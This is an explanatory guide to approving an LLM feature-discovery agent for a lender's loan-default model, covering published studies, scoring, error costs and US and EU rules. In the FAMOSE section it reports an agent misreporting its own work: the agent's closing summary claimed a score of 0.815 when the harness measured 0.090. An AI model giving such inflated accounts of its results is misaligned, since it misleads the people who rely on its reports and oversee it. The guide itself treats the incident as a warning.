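# Deciding whether to deploy an LLM agent that discovers features in data

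## What a feature-discovery agent does and what is being decided

Feature engineering turns raw data into variables, called features, that a statistical model can use to predict an outcome. A feature is a measurable property of a case, such as a loan applicant's debt divided by income. Data scientists have long designed features by hand, which *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) describes as one of the most time-consuming parts of building a model on tabular data. A feature-discovery agent is a large language model with tools that takes over much of this work. It proposes features or relationships, tests them on data and reports the ones it keeps.

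A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it follow instructions and write computer code. On its own it only returns text, but it becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running some code, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 45 such systems for data work and describes the usual parts around the model as a profile that sets its role, a memory, a planning module, and an action module that runs code or calls tools. The harness is all the software around the model, including the prompts and the rules for when to stop. A run is one complete execution of the agent on one dataset.

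The word "feature" can also refer to something different, a pattern of activity inside a neural network, which is the subject of *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026).

### A lender with 200,000 loans

A hypothetical lender has records of 200,000 past loans. Each record has 60 variables, such as the borrower's income, existing debts and time in their current job, and shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The lender already uses a model to turn these variables into a default-risk score for each new applicant, and it wants an agent to propose features that would make the score more accurate. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses a real dataset of this kind, with 26 attributes for each of about 396,000 loans issued between 2007 and 2016 from the peer-to-peer platform LendingClub.

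Someone at the lender has to decide whether to approve the agent and, if so, at what level of use. At the lowest level, the agent suggests features that analysts can use or ignore. Under reviewed adoption, a feature enters the default model after a person has checked and approved it. Under automatic adoption, features enter the model without human review. A false finding wastes an analyst's afternoon at the lowest level, but under automatic adoption it can lead the lender to reject applicants who would have repaid. The approver cannot assume that the agent's builders have dealt with this risk, because over 90 percent of the systems that Rahman and colleagues surveyed lack explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

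To test the agent, the lender first divides the loans into three sets. Suppose 120,000 are training data, from which the default model learns how the variables relate to default. Another 40,000 are validation data, on which the agent checks whether a proposed feature helps. The last 40,000 are held-out data, which neither the agent nor its selection step sees before the final test. The lender needs this third set because the validation results become less reliable as the agent tries more features. If the agent tries 200 worthless features, and one in twenty looks helpful on the validation loans by luck, ten will pass. Most of the ten won't help on new loans, so the test on held-out data will expose them. This works only once, because if the lender sends the agent back to work after a disappointing result and tests on the same loans again, those loans are serving as validation data.

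Splitting the data does not protect against data leakage, the use of information that would not be available at decision time or that comes from the test data. A column that counts calls from the collections department predicts default very well in all three sets, because the calls begin after the borrower has stopped paying. The LendingClub study dropped five columns before modelling, partly because of possible leakage.

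Most studies of these agents report a score called ROC-AUC (AUC for short). For the lender, each defaulted loan is paired with each repaid loan, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the defaulted loan the higher risk. Two defaulted and five repaid loans make ten pairs, so if the model orders eight of them correctly, the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

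### One run, step by step

*FAMOSE* (Burghardt, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature-discovery agent of the same name from Amazon and includes the transcript of a run on a small textbook problem. The data cover 625 settings of a balance scale, with four columns for the weight and arm length on each side. The task is to predict whether the scale tips left, tips right or stays level.

The agent starts with a prompt that gives it a role, the question to answer and a description of every column, and it has a tool that lists the column names and data types. It then proposes features and explains them. In this run, it proposed seven features based on the turning force on each side, which is weight times distance, including the difference between the two forces. Next, it writes a short Python function for a feature. If the code fails or refers to a column that does not exist, the harness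 makes the agent correct it. The harness also withholds the outcome column so that the function cannot copy the answer.

An evaluation tool then trains XGBoost, a widely used prediction method based on decision trees, with and without the new feature, and returns the difference in score on data kept out of training. The prompt sets a target of a one percent improvement, and the agent revises its ideas and tries again until it reaches the target or has taken ten steps. The harness then re-tests all the candidates from that round, keeps the best one if it helps, and starts a new round that builds on it. A run ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if six rounds bring no improvement. FAMOSE leaves the final selection to a conventional algorithm that favours columns closely related to the outcome and penalises columns that duplicate one another. In the balance scale example, the algorithm kept only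 the difference in turning force, and the model's predictions became perfect.

In its closing message for this run, the agent reported a performance score of 0.815 for its feature, but the harness measured a true improvement of 0.090. The feature was genuine, but the agent had made up the score, and only the automatic re-test revealed the difference. An approver should therefore take results from the testing tool's logs and never from the agent's summary.

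Burghardt and colleagues ran FAMOSE mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, from late 2024, and repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Newer models have since replaced both. Across the 19 classification tasks in their results table, FAMOSE raised AUC by an average of 0.32 percent over XGBoost with the original columns. CAAFE, an older LLM method, achieved the same gain, and they found no statistically significant difference between FAMOSE and the best existing methods. On seven tasks that involve predicting a number, such as a house price, the typical error fell by 2.0 percent.

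The average gains come almost entirely from three datasets. AUC rose from 0.914 to 1.0 on the balance scale dataset and from 0.974 to 0.994 on a dataset of board-game endgames. The other 17 tasks show an average loss of roughly a third of a percent, calculated from the published table. Nearly all of the 2.0 percent improvement comes from a dataset on forest fires, where the paper's control experiment cut the error just as much by running only the selection step on the original columns, with no new features. On 1,000 German credit applications, the dataset closest to the lender's problem, AUC fell from 0.771 to 0.757, although scores varied so much between test portions that the drop may be noise. On a million bank-account applications screened for fraud, AUC stayed at 0.886.

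The agent may help most where a decisive formula exists but is missing from the table, as with the balance scale, and add little where XGBoost already extracts most of the useful information in the columns. A new test would be needed to show whether a 2026 model would do better in the same harness. First trials with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, showed weaker performance, so an approval should name both the model and the harness.

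### Three kinds of output

FAMOSE produces new columns computed from a table, like the difference in turning force or, for the lender, debt divided by income. This is the most common kind, and *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 methods for it. *KnowFeat* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example for finance, an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent follows the same cycle of proposing, testing and revising, but draws on a library of regulatory indicators, detection rules and expert opinions. It also stores a provenance record for each feature it accepts, which traces the feature back to the data, code, sources and reasoning behind it.

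Other agents extract attributes from text. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) had GPT-5.4 propose about 90 attributes per round, each with a name, a short list of allowed values and a description. One attribute for Kickstarter crowdfunding projects was the target audience, with values such as "mass_market", "niche_hobby" and "families". A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, then read every project title and picked a value. The harness scored the resulting columns, selected up to ten, and showed GPT-5.4 pairs of projects that the prediction model still ranked in the wrong order, as a hint for the next round. Ten such attributes raised AUC on Kickstarter from 0.744 to 0.764. The lender could do the same with applicants' explanations of what the loan is for. This would add a source of error, because a model has to label each new application and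 can label it wrongly even when the attribute's definition is sound.

The third kind is a hypothesis about what drives the outcome. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which introduces an agent called HypAgent, gives the example that a gap of more than 47 days since the last purchase raises the probability of leaving by six percentage points for all customers. Such a hypothesis specifies the variables, the shape of their relationship (here a threshold), its direction, the size of the effect and the population it holds for. It can have the right variables and still be wrong about any of the rest. It also makes a causal claim, which a computed column does not. Debt divided by income may help a model predict default without causing default. Past loan data alone is seldom enough to show that cutting a borrower's debt would lower the risk, because that is a claim about the effect of an intervention.

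### Counting what the agent gets right

A tester needs the ground truth, the features or causes known to be in the data, to score an agent's findings. Nobody has a complete list of what makes borrowers default, so researchers build datasets in which they know the features or causes. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had an LLM write 200 job-application letters with planted features such as years of experience and level of education. The benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* generates tables from hidden causal models, and some of the tables have the column structure of real loan datasets.

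Suppose the lender builds an artificial loan book in the same way and plants ten causes of default. The agent reports twelve findings, of which six match planted causes, two more are true consequences of how the data was generated, and four are false. Precision is the share of reported findings that are true, here 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the true, relevant features that the agent finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. Counting only exact matches with the planted list would lower precision to 50 percent, so published precision figures are comparable only if they use the same counting rule. Neither number means much alone, because an agent that reports only one planted cause has perfect precision but 10 percent coverage, while an agent that reports every conceivable combination of columns has full coverage but very low precision.

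Ten planted causes are also very few. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated tests. For 6 out of 10, the interval runs from about 31 to 83 percent, so the agent could be poor or good. For 60 out of 100, it runs from about 50 to 69 percent.

### Why accuracy settles none of the three criteria

The approver has to establish the interpretability, trustworthiness and coverage of the agent's findings. Interpretability means that a person can understand what a feature measures, and that it does measure what its name says. Ouyang, Wang and Fang (2025), in *FELA*, add that people also need to know how a feature came about. Trustworthiness means that the findings are real and that repeated runs agree, both of which can be tested. Coverage means that the agent has not missed much of importance.

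Arnaudo and colleagues give a good reason not to skip all three and look only at whether the default model predicts better. They tried to predict which of two replies had changed someone's mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that persuaded them. The table gives the accuracy of several sets of features on the same 800 held-out pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-5.4 mini scored the replies on the readable features.

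| Features | Number | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, discovered from the data | 16 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5% |
| Opaque numerical encoding of the text | 3,072 | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0% |
| Readable, proposed by GPT-5.4 without seeing any data | 16 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6% |
| Length of the reply in words | 1 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |

The intervals overlap heavily. An encoding of 3,072 numbers that no one can read scores about as well as 16 named features, so the score doesn't measure interpretability. A list that GPT-5.4 wrote from a description of the task, without seeing any data, scores about as well as the list discovered from the data, so a respectable score doesn't prove that the agent has discovered anything. The score doesn't measure coverage either. The 16 features written without data overlapped so much that they amounted to about four independent dimensions, compared with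 six or seven for the discovered features, yet their accuracy was less than one point lower.

Eight hundred pairs are too few to detect a difference of a point or two. The lender's 40,000 held-out loans would give much tighter intervals, but the result would still measure only accuracy. A leaked column raises accuracy on the archived loans but fails on new applicants. If two causes of default usually move together, an agent that finds only one of them loses almost no accuracy until a recession makes them diverge. A feature that matters for one loan in a hundred hardly changes the AUC, even though it applies to 2,000 of the lender's past borrowers.

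In credit, changes in accuracy can be tiny. *The FM Agent* (2025) used an agent to engineer features for predicting default among American Express customers. The agent started with 1,097 features and a score of 0.795, and raised the score by 0.003.

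## Fix the use, the cost of errors and the legal duties first

How precise an agent must be, and how much it must cover, depends on its use. An agent that is right half the time can be useful to an analyst who wants ideas, but it can do serious damage if its findings go straight into a model that predicts loan defaults. Before the approver can set pass marks, the lender has to settle what will happen to the agent's output, what each kind of error would cost, and which legal duties apply. It should do this before anyone sees a test result, because a team that already has a score of 70 percent will be tempted to decide that 70 percent is enough.

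### Three levels of use

The levels of use differ in who has to prove what. With suggestions, the analyst turns an idea into a feature by writing or checking the code, testing it and defending it to colleagues. Under reviewed adoption, the feature arrives finished, with a name, code and a test result, and the reviewer has to find what is wrong with it. Under automatic adoption, nobody looks at the feature until monitoring detects a problem, so all the evidence has to exist before the deployment is approved.

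A lender can move from one level to another without deciding to. If a reviewer receives 60 features on a Friday afternoon and approves them all, the lender is in effect adopting features automatically. US bank examiners may look for this. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining how banks use generative and agentic AI. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and high-volume approvals may undermine the oversight.

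The level of use is separate from how independently the agent works. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents from L0 to L5 on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. An L2 agent carries out procedures inside a pipeline that people designed, an L3 agent designs the pipeline while people supervise, and an L4 agent works without supervision. FAMOSE, the Amazon agent described earlier, is probably at L2, because its harness fixes the order of the steps. The lender could still let FAMOSE write features directly into the default model, which would be riskier than having a more independent L3 agent plan a whole analysis and send the results to an analyst as suggestions. The OCC (2026) similarly notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

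### Frozen code or a live agent

FAMOSE produces short Python functions. The lender can use them as frozen code, switching the agent off and computing the same features for every new applicant. A live agent instead keeps running in production, either proposing new features as more loans come in or reading each application itself.

*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefits of freezing an LLM's rules as code. The researchers wanted to predict which startup founders would succeed, using a benchmark of 4,500 career profiles. Earlier systems used an LLM to answer questions about each founder, such as whether the person had grown a company past 200 employees. Each question took 4,500 calls, and the answer for the same founder could change between runs. Mahesh and colleagues showed 120 of the profiles to GPT-5.2, a model from December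 2025, and had it write 30 rules in Python, then repeated this once with feedback on the gaps. One rule checks whether the founder attended a top-50 university and had already sold a company or taken one public. The rules then ran on every profile without the LLM, so the same profile always gets the same answer, and anyone who doubts an answer can read the line of code that produced it.

Freezing a wrong rule doesn't correct it. The harness kept a rule if matching founders succeeded more often than average and the difference passed a significance test. About one worthless rule in twenty would pass that test by luck and then give the same bad answer every time. Mahesh and colleagues accept this rate because they also test the final model by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. But they had already used all 4,500 founders to choose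 the rules, including the founders in each test portion, so this second check is weaker than it sounds. Of the founders the final model picked, 37.5 percent succeeded, compared with 9 percent of all founders. That is a useful improvement for a rare event, but the model is still wrong about most of its picks and would repeat the same errors if run again.

Freezing the code also preserves the result of one run. A second run of the agent might have produced different rules, and a reader could not tell this from the frozen code.

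Features extracted from text, like those in the Kickstarter study, can't be frozen completely because an LLM still has to label each new case. A lender that relied on them would be running an LLM as part of its decision process, and would need to keep the model version fixed and check the labels.

A live agent is much harder to approve than frozen code because it can change after it passes the test, for example when the supplier updates the model or someone edits a prompt. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, under the OCC framework, validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes with such updates. For the lender, the sensible starting point is to run the agent offline, freeze the features it finds and leave it switched off until the next planned rebuild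 of the default model. The lender would need a specific reason to do otherwise, such as fraud patterns that change within days.

### Four errors and who pays for them

The agent can make four kinds of error, and the person harmed by an error is often not the person who approved the agent.

| Error | Who bears it in lending | Who bears it in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| False feature: the pattern does not hold for new cases | Applicants whom the model wrongly refuses; the lender, when it makes bad loans | Patients who get treatment they don't need or miss treatment they do |
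| Misnamed feature: it predicts, but measures something other than its name | Refused applicants, who receive a wrong reason; the lender, which has to answer for it | Patients whose doctor acts on a cause that the feature doesn't measure |
| Missed feature: a real and relevant pattern stays undiscovered | Good applicants whom the existing variables describe badly; the lender, which carries a risk it cannot see | Patients whose warning sign is not in the model |
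| Unstable feature: one run finds it and the next does not | Applicants near the cut-off, whose result depends on which run the lender kept | Research teams and trial volunteers who spend time on leads that vanish |

A misnamed feature is easy to overlook because it can still improve predictions. Suppose the agent writes a feature called "job stability" whose code counts how many employment fields an applicant filled in. People who leave fields blank may well default more often, so the feature makes the credit score more accurate. But an applicant refused for "insufficient job stability" may spend two years in a job they dislike when completing the form would have fixed the problem. In a hospital, a feature called "kidney function" might count how many kidney tests doctors have ordered. It would predict illness because doctors order tests for patients they already worry about, but it would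 fail for patients nobody has worried about yet.

The lender will also find some of these errors more easily than others. If a false feature leads to bad loans, the defaults show up in the accounts. But when the feature causes the lender to refuse applicants, there is no record of the error, because the lender does not learn whether they would have repaid. A missed feature leaves no record either. An approver who relies on complaints and losses to reveal problems will therefore mostly learn about false features that led to bad loans.

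### The precision at which adoption pays

A simple calculation connects the cost of errors to a pass mark. Let B be the benefit of adopting a true feature, C the cost of adopting a false one, and p the agent's precision. If the lender adopts everything the agent reports, the average value of a feature is

p·B − (1 − p)·C

This is above zero only if p is greater than C/(B + C). Suppose a true feature is worth $10,000 to the lender and a false one costs $90,000, including the cost of wrongly refusing applicants, finding the fault and rebuilding the default model. Unreviewed adoption then pays only if precision is above 90/100, or 0.9. The agent that scored 67 percent on the artificial loan book in the previous section would lose the lender $280,000, because its eight true findings would earn $80,000 and its four false ones would cost $360,000.

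The break-even precision depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. If the same agent only makes suggestions, and a false one wastes an afternoon worth 1, the break-even precision falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent, which the agent comfortably exceeds.

Reviewed adoption needs three more quantities. Let t be the share of true features that the reviewer passes, s the share of false features that the reviewer catches, and V the cost of reviewing one proposal. The average value per proposal becomes

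p·t·B − (1 − p)(1 − s)·C − V

Suppose an agent has a precision of 0.5, a reviewer passes 90 percent of the true features, and each review costs 2. With each true feature worth 10, the agent brings in 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 per proposal, or 2.5 after the cost of review. Half of all proposals are false and each one that gets through costs 90, so letting them all through would cost the lender 45 per proposal. The lender therefore breaks even only if the reviewer lets through no more than 2.5/45, or 5.6 percent, of the false features, which means catching about 94 percent.

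With the other numbers unchanged, the demand on the reviewer depends heavily on the agent:

| Agent's precision | Share of false features the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 20% | Review loses money even if the reviewer catches all of them |
| 30% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 32% |

Human review is therefore a poor remedy for a weak agent. At a precision of 20 percent, the true features are worth less than the reviewer's time. At 30 percent, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is almost perfect, even though most of the features they read are false. Review is most valuable when precision is in the middle of the range. Once the agent's precision passes roughly 96.5 percent, a reviewer who catches 94 percent of false features is no longer worth the cost, although legal duties may still require review.

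The lender must measure both p and s, because a wrong guess at either can reverse the result. Measuring p requires data with known answers, and measuring s requires hiding known false features among the real proposals.

The prices are the weakest part of the calculation. Converting a tiny gain in a model's score, like the one in the American Express study, into money requires assumptions about loan volumes, losses and competitors. There is no agreed price for a missed diagnosis. C is also an average over very different events. A false feature does hardly any harm if the default model gives it almost no weight, but one leaked column can spoil the whole model. A lender that expects leaked columns should use a much higher C, or leave leakage out of the average and reject any agent that lets it through.

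The required precision also depends on whose costs C includes. If the lender counts only its own losses from a false feature, C might be 15, and the required precision drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The other 75 falls on applicants who never agreed to the experiment. They pay it as higher rent when they cannot buy a flat, or as interest on a worse loan from another lender. The approver should write down whose costs C includes, because this choice can shift the required precision by more than any improvement to the agent could raise its actual precision.

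Finally, the formula covers only features that the agent reports. It doesn't account for features the agent missed or for whether a second run would report the same features, so coverage and repeatability need separate pass marks. Legal duties do too, because a lender can't make up for an unlawful refusal letter with the profit from a good feature.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives refused credit applicants a right to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply answer that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons based on factors the system actually scored. It must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how that factor relates to creditworthiness.

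Any feature in the default model can therefore end up in a letter. A reason such as "Debt too high for your income" is easy to understand. But an agent could just as easily produce the logarithm of the number of open accounts multiplied by the months since the last change of address, and an honest one-line description of that would mean nothing to the reader. The "job stability" feature would be worse, because its description would be clear but false.

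Regulation B requires less validation, but lenders that score an applicant's age must use a statistically sound system and revalidate it periodically. For 25 months, a consumer lender generally has to keep the application, the information it used and the reasons it stated for its decision. All these duties apply to the credit decision, so they cover each feature from the day it enters the model but not an agent that only proposes features.

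### US bank guidance on models and agents

The main US reference on model risk was a 2011 letter called SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. A supplier that still advertises compliance with SR 11-7 is citing a withdrawn document.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The lender's default model fits this definition, but debt divided by income does not, because the guidance excludes simple arithmetic. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving, so the guidance does not cover the agent that may have supplied half of the default model's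 inputs. The guidance leaves the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for such systems.

In practice, the agent's features are still scrutinised as part of the default model. Validation under the guidance has three components. The first is conceptual soundness, which includes assessing and documenting the key modelling choices, assumptions and selection of data, so a bank would have to justify a feature whether an analyst or an agent thought of it. The other two are comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model for as long as it is in use. Validation generally comes before first use, and independent experts with enough standing to force changes should challenge the work. The guidance is less strict about explanation and documentation. It lists interpretability measures as one practical option and says documentation should be adequate. The timing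 of validation also depends on how often and how much the model changes. If new features were adopted automatically, each one would change the default model, and a bank that followed the guidance would have trouble validating fast enough.

The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance with the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though supervisors can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if their models are unusually widespread or complex or their business goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 examination guide on credit scoring models, so small banks have less official advice on validating credit scores than they had a year earlier.

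The examiner framework in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) partly fills the gap left by the footnote. Federal agencies began using "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence after an executive order in October 2026. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, and the uses it lists include credit decisions and risk management. The OCC wants stricter controls where failure could have greater consequences, with tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation for the most serious uses. The document creates no new requirements, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It still gives an approver a good idea of what an examiner may ask.

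The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework scores explanation by whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal purposes such as refusal notices. The article also reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The framework's sixteen components include separate ones for testing, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge.

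This is the only US document here that covers an agent that only proposes features, because it applies to a bank's use of the technology whether or not the technology makes decisions. Such an agent should fall in a lower tier than one that scores applicants, but it may not qualify for the lowest. Greenberg Traurig describes the lowest tier as tools under full human control with no exposure to sensitive data, and the lender's agent reads the income and debts of 200,000 people. Giving the agent data without names, or an artificial copy of the loan book, might help it qualify.

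A bank with a state charter faces similar questions from state examiners. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that by June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, according to three unnamed sources. If the hypothetical lender is not a bank, none of this guidance applies to it directly, but Regulation B does.

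### The FDA's framework for drug decisions

In medicine, the duties depend even more on where the finding will be used. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for AI that produces information to support decisions on the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The framework is not binding, and the FDA drug centre's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft.

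The FDA explains that the framework is for assessing whether a model is credible for one "context of use", meaning a specific role in answering a specific question, rather than in general. The law firm Sterne Kessler counts seven steps. The company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Next, it plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model is adequate for that role. An approver should follow a similar order for a feature-discovery agent, settling the use and the stakes before the tests.

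For explanation, the draft calls for a description of the model, including its features and how the developers selected them. An agent's provenance records would help with this description. The plan determines the validation and documentation needed, and a higher-risk use needs more of both.

An agent that only proposes features will often fall outside the framework. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, points out that the draft excludes drug discovery. The framework therefore doesn't apply when a company only lets an agent search laboratory data for possible signs of who will respond to a drug. If the company then uses one of those signs to choose patients for a trial, and submits the trial as evidence that the drug works, the feature becomes part of the case for approval. The company will need records of how the agent found it, and these are hard to create afterwards. The framework concerns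 drug approvals, so it doesn't cover a hospital that uses a feature to guide the care of its own patients. The FDA issued a separate draft for AI-enabled medical devices in the same month.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, is also high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A lender that approves an agent now for a loan-default model it expects to use into 2028 should plan for these duties.

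Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, people seriously affected by such a system's output will be able to ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which goes further than a list of reasons. The Act also requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the developer defined beforehand, so a lender that chose its pass marks after seeing the scores would have trouble complying. The technical documentation has to describe how the developer built the system, including any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how the developer used them.

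An agent that only proposes features does not assess anyone's creditworthiness, so it is probably not high-risk in itself. The model that predicts loan defaults is high-risk, and its documentation would have to record the agent's part in building it. If the agent stays in production and labels each applicant's explanation of what the loan is for, it is helping to score people, and the lender should treat it as part of the high-risk system.

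## Test whether each feature means what its name says

A feature-discovery agent writes both a feature's code and its name, and a harness can approve the feature without comparing the two. KnowFeat, the finance agent from the first section, checks that each candidate's code runs, that its values separate the two outcomes better than random numbers do, and that it improves the prediction model. A column named "job stability" that really counts completed form fields could pass all three checks. The false name would then appear in refusal letters, so the lender needs a separate test of what each feature measures.

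### Four meanings of interpretability

People call a feature interpretable for four different reasons, and a feature can satisfy some of them without the others.

| What a person can do | Who needs it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Read the name | An analyst sorting through suggestions | Choosing which ideas to pursue |
| Follow the formula | A reviewer or validator | Finding bugs, leaked columns and odd choices |
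| Rely on the description | A refused applicant, a doctor, an examiner | Acting on the stated reason |
| Predict the value for a new case | A loan officer handling an appeal | Explaining what would change the result |

Debt divided by income satisfies all four. The "job stability" column has a readable name and formula but a false description. A text attribute, such as the target audience of a Kickstarter project, has a readable name but no formula, because GPT-4.1-nano picked each value after reading the project's title. Barlier and Skrlj say these titles are usually 3 to 12 words long, so even someone who fully understood the definition might not guess which audience the model would pick.

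A readable name is nearly enough for suggestions, but once a feature enters the default model, the lender can't do without a correct description.

### Names tested against planted signals

To check a feature's name, a tester has to know what the feature should measure. Arnaudo and colleagues knew this because they deliberately varied 18 properties across their 200 cover letters, which respond to a real Google advertisement for a security software engineer. Sixteen of the properties are signals that a good method should discover, such as years of experience (3, 5 or 7), highest degree, prestige of the employer and open-source work. The other two are controls, namely the number of skills mentioned, which duplicates some of the 16 signals, and the number of spelling mistakes, which has nothing to do with the job.

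They then scored each discovered feature on its correlation with the planted signals. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is near 0 when two measures do not rise and fall together. The study uses four measures:

- A feature *tracks* a signal if the correlation between them, ignoring its sign, is above 0.4.
- A feature is *about* a signal if their names are close in meaning. A text-embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers, measures the closeness, and the threshold is a level that 95 percent of unrelated pairs of names stay below.
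- A feature is *attributable* to one signal if it tracks that signal and the signal accounts for more than half of the feature's total squared correlation. A feature with correlations of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 passes, because 0.64 is 83 percent of the total of 0.77. One with correlations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 fails because it blends three things.
- *Overlap* is the average correlation between a signal and the attributable features other than the one that tracks it best. Lower is better.

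"Job stability" shows why tracking and being about something need separate tests. The column tracks form completion almost perfectly and is not about it.

To discover the features, Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare the letters two at a time rather than all 200 at once. For each pair, the model described the differences in its own words and picked the letter that showed more of each quality. Each letter was in 40 comparisons, for a total of 4,000. GPT-5.4 then grouped different phrasings of the same quality into one feature.

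A statistical model turns these remarks into a score for each letter on each feature. Let Δ be the difference between two letters' true scores. The model assumes that the LLM mentions the feature with probability

σ(f(Δ) + γ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability, f(Δ) = log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference in either direction, and γ is the LLM's baseline tendency to mention that feature. When the LLM mentions it, it picks the first letter as the stronger one with probability σ(Δ + β), where β is any bias towards the letter that comes first. With γ = −2.5 and β = 0, a difference of 2 gives a 38 percent chance of a mention and, after a mention, an 88 percent chance of picking the right letter. With no difference, the chance of a mention falls to 14 percent. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best explain all the remarks. It also takes into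 account when the LLM doesn't mention a feature, because the LLM probably saw little difference in those cases.

The same model supplies a reliability filter, which drops a feature if less than 75 percent of the spread in its scores reflects real differences between letters, or if the comparisons leave the scores poorly determined. "Narrative framing and tone" came up in 16 percent of GPT-5.4 mini's comparisons, but so inconsistently that the filter dropped it. The filter kept "employer prestige", which came up in only 7 percent but did so consistently. In total, the filter reduced 32 features to 21.

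The table compares this method with two ways of asking GPT-5.4 directly. In the first, GPT-5.4 read all the letters at once and wrote a scoring guide. In the second, it wrote a guide from each of 27 random samples of 40 letters, and another call merged the guides. GPT-5.4 mini then scored every letter with the guide.

| | Pairwise comparisons | GPT-5.4, all letters at once | GPT-5.4, 27 samples |
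|---|---|---|---|
| Planted signals tracked | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Tracked by a feature that is also about them | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Features attributable to one signal | 16 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 11 of 23 |
| Overlap | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| Cost | $3.45 | $0.26 | $2.35 |

GPT-5.4 gave a fitting name to every signal it tracked, except one in the last column. The more common fault was a feature that mixed several signals or matched none, as 8 of the 21 features from the single query did. A lender that used such a feature in its default model could not truthfully say which single thing the feature measures. Even when 20 rounds of scoring raised the cost of the single query to $3.42, it still tracked 13 signals, so GPT-5.4 had missed the other three in the first place.

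The perfect score for pairwise comparisons was somewhat lucky. When Arnaudo and colleagues resampled the comparisons and regrouped the remarks, the method usually tracked 14 or 15 signals. Its lead over the single query is more reliable than its exact score. It tracked more signals in 48 of 50 resampled sets of letters, with an average lead of about two.

The reliability filter keeps features that are measured consistently, even if their names are wrong. It kept one called "Go experience", although the designers had put the same statement about the Go programming language in every letter. GPT-5.4 mini may have been reacting to sentences about other skills that also mention Go.

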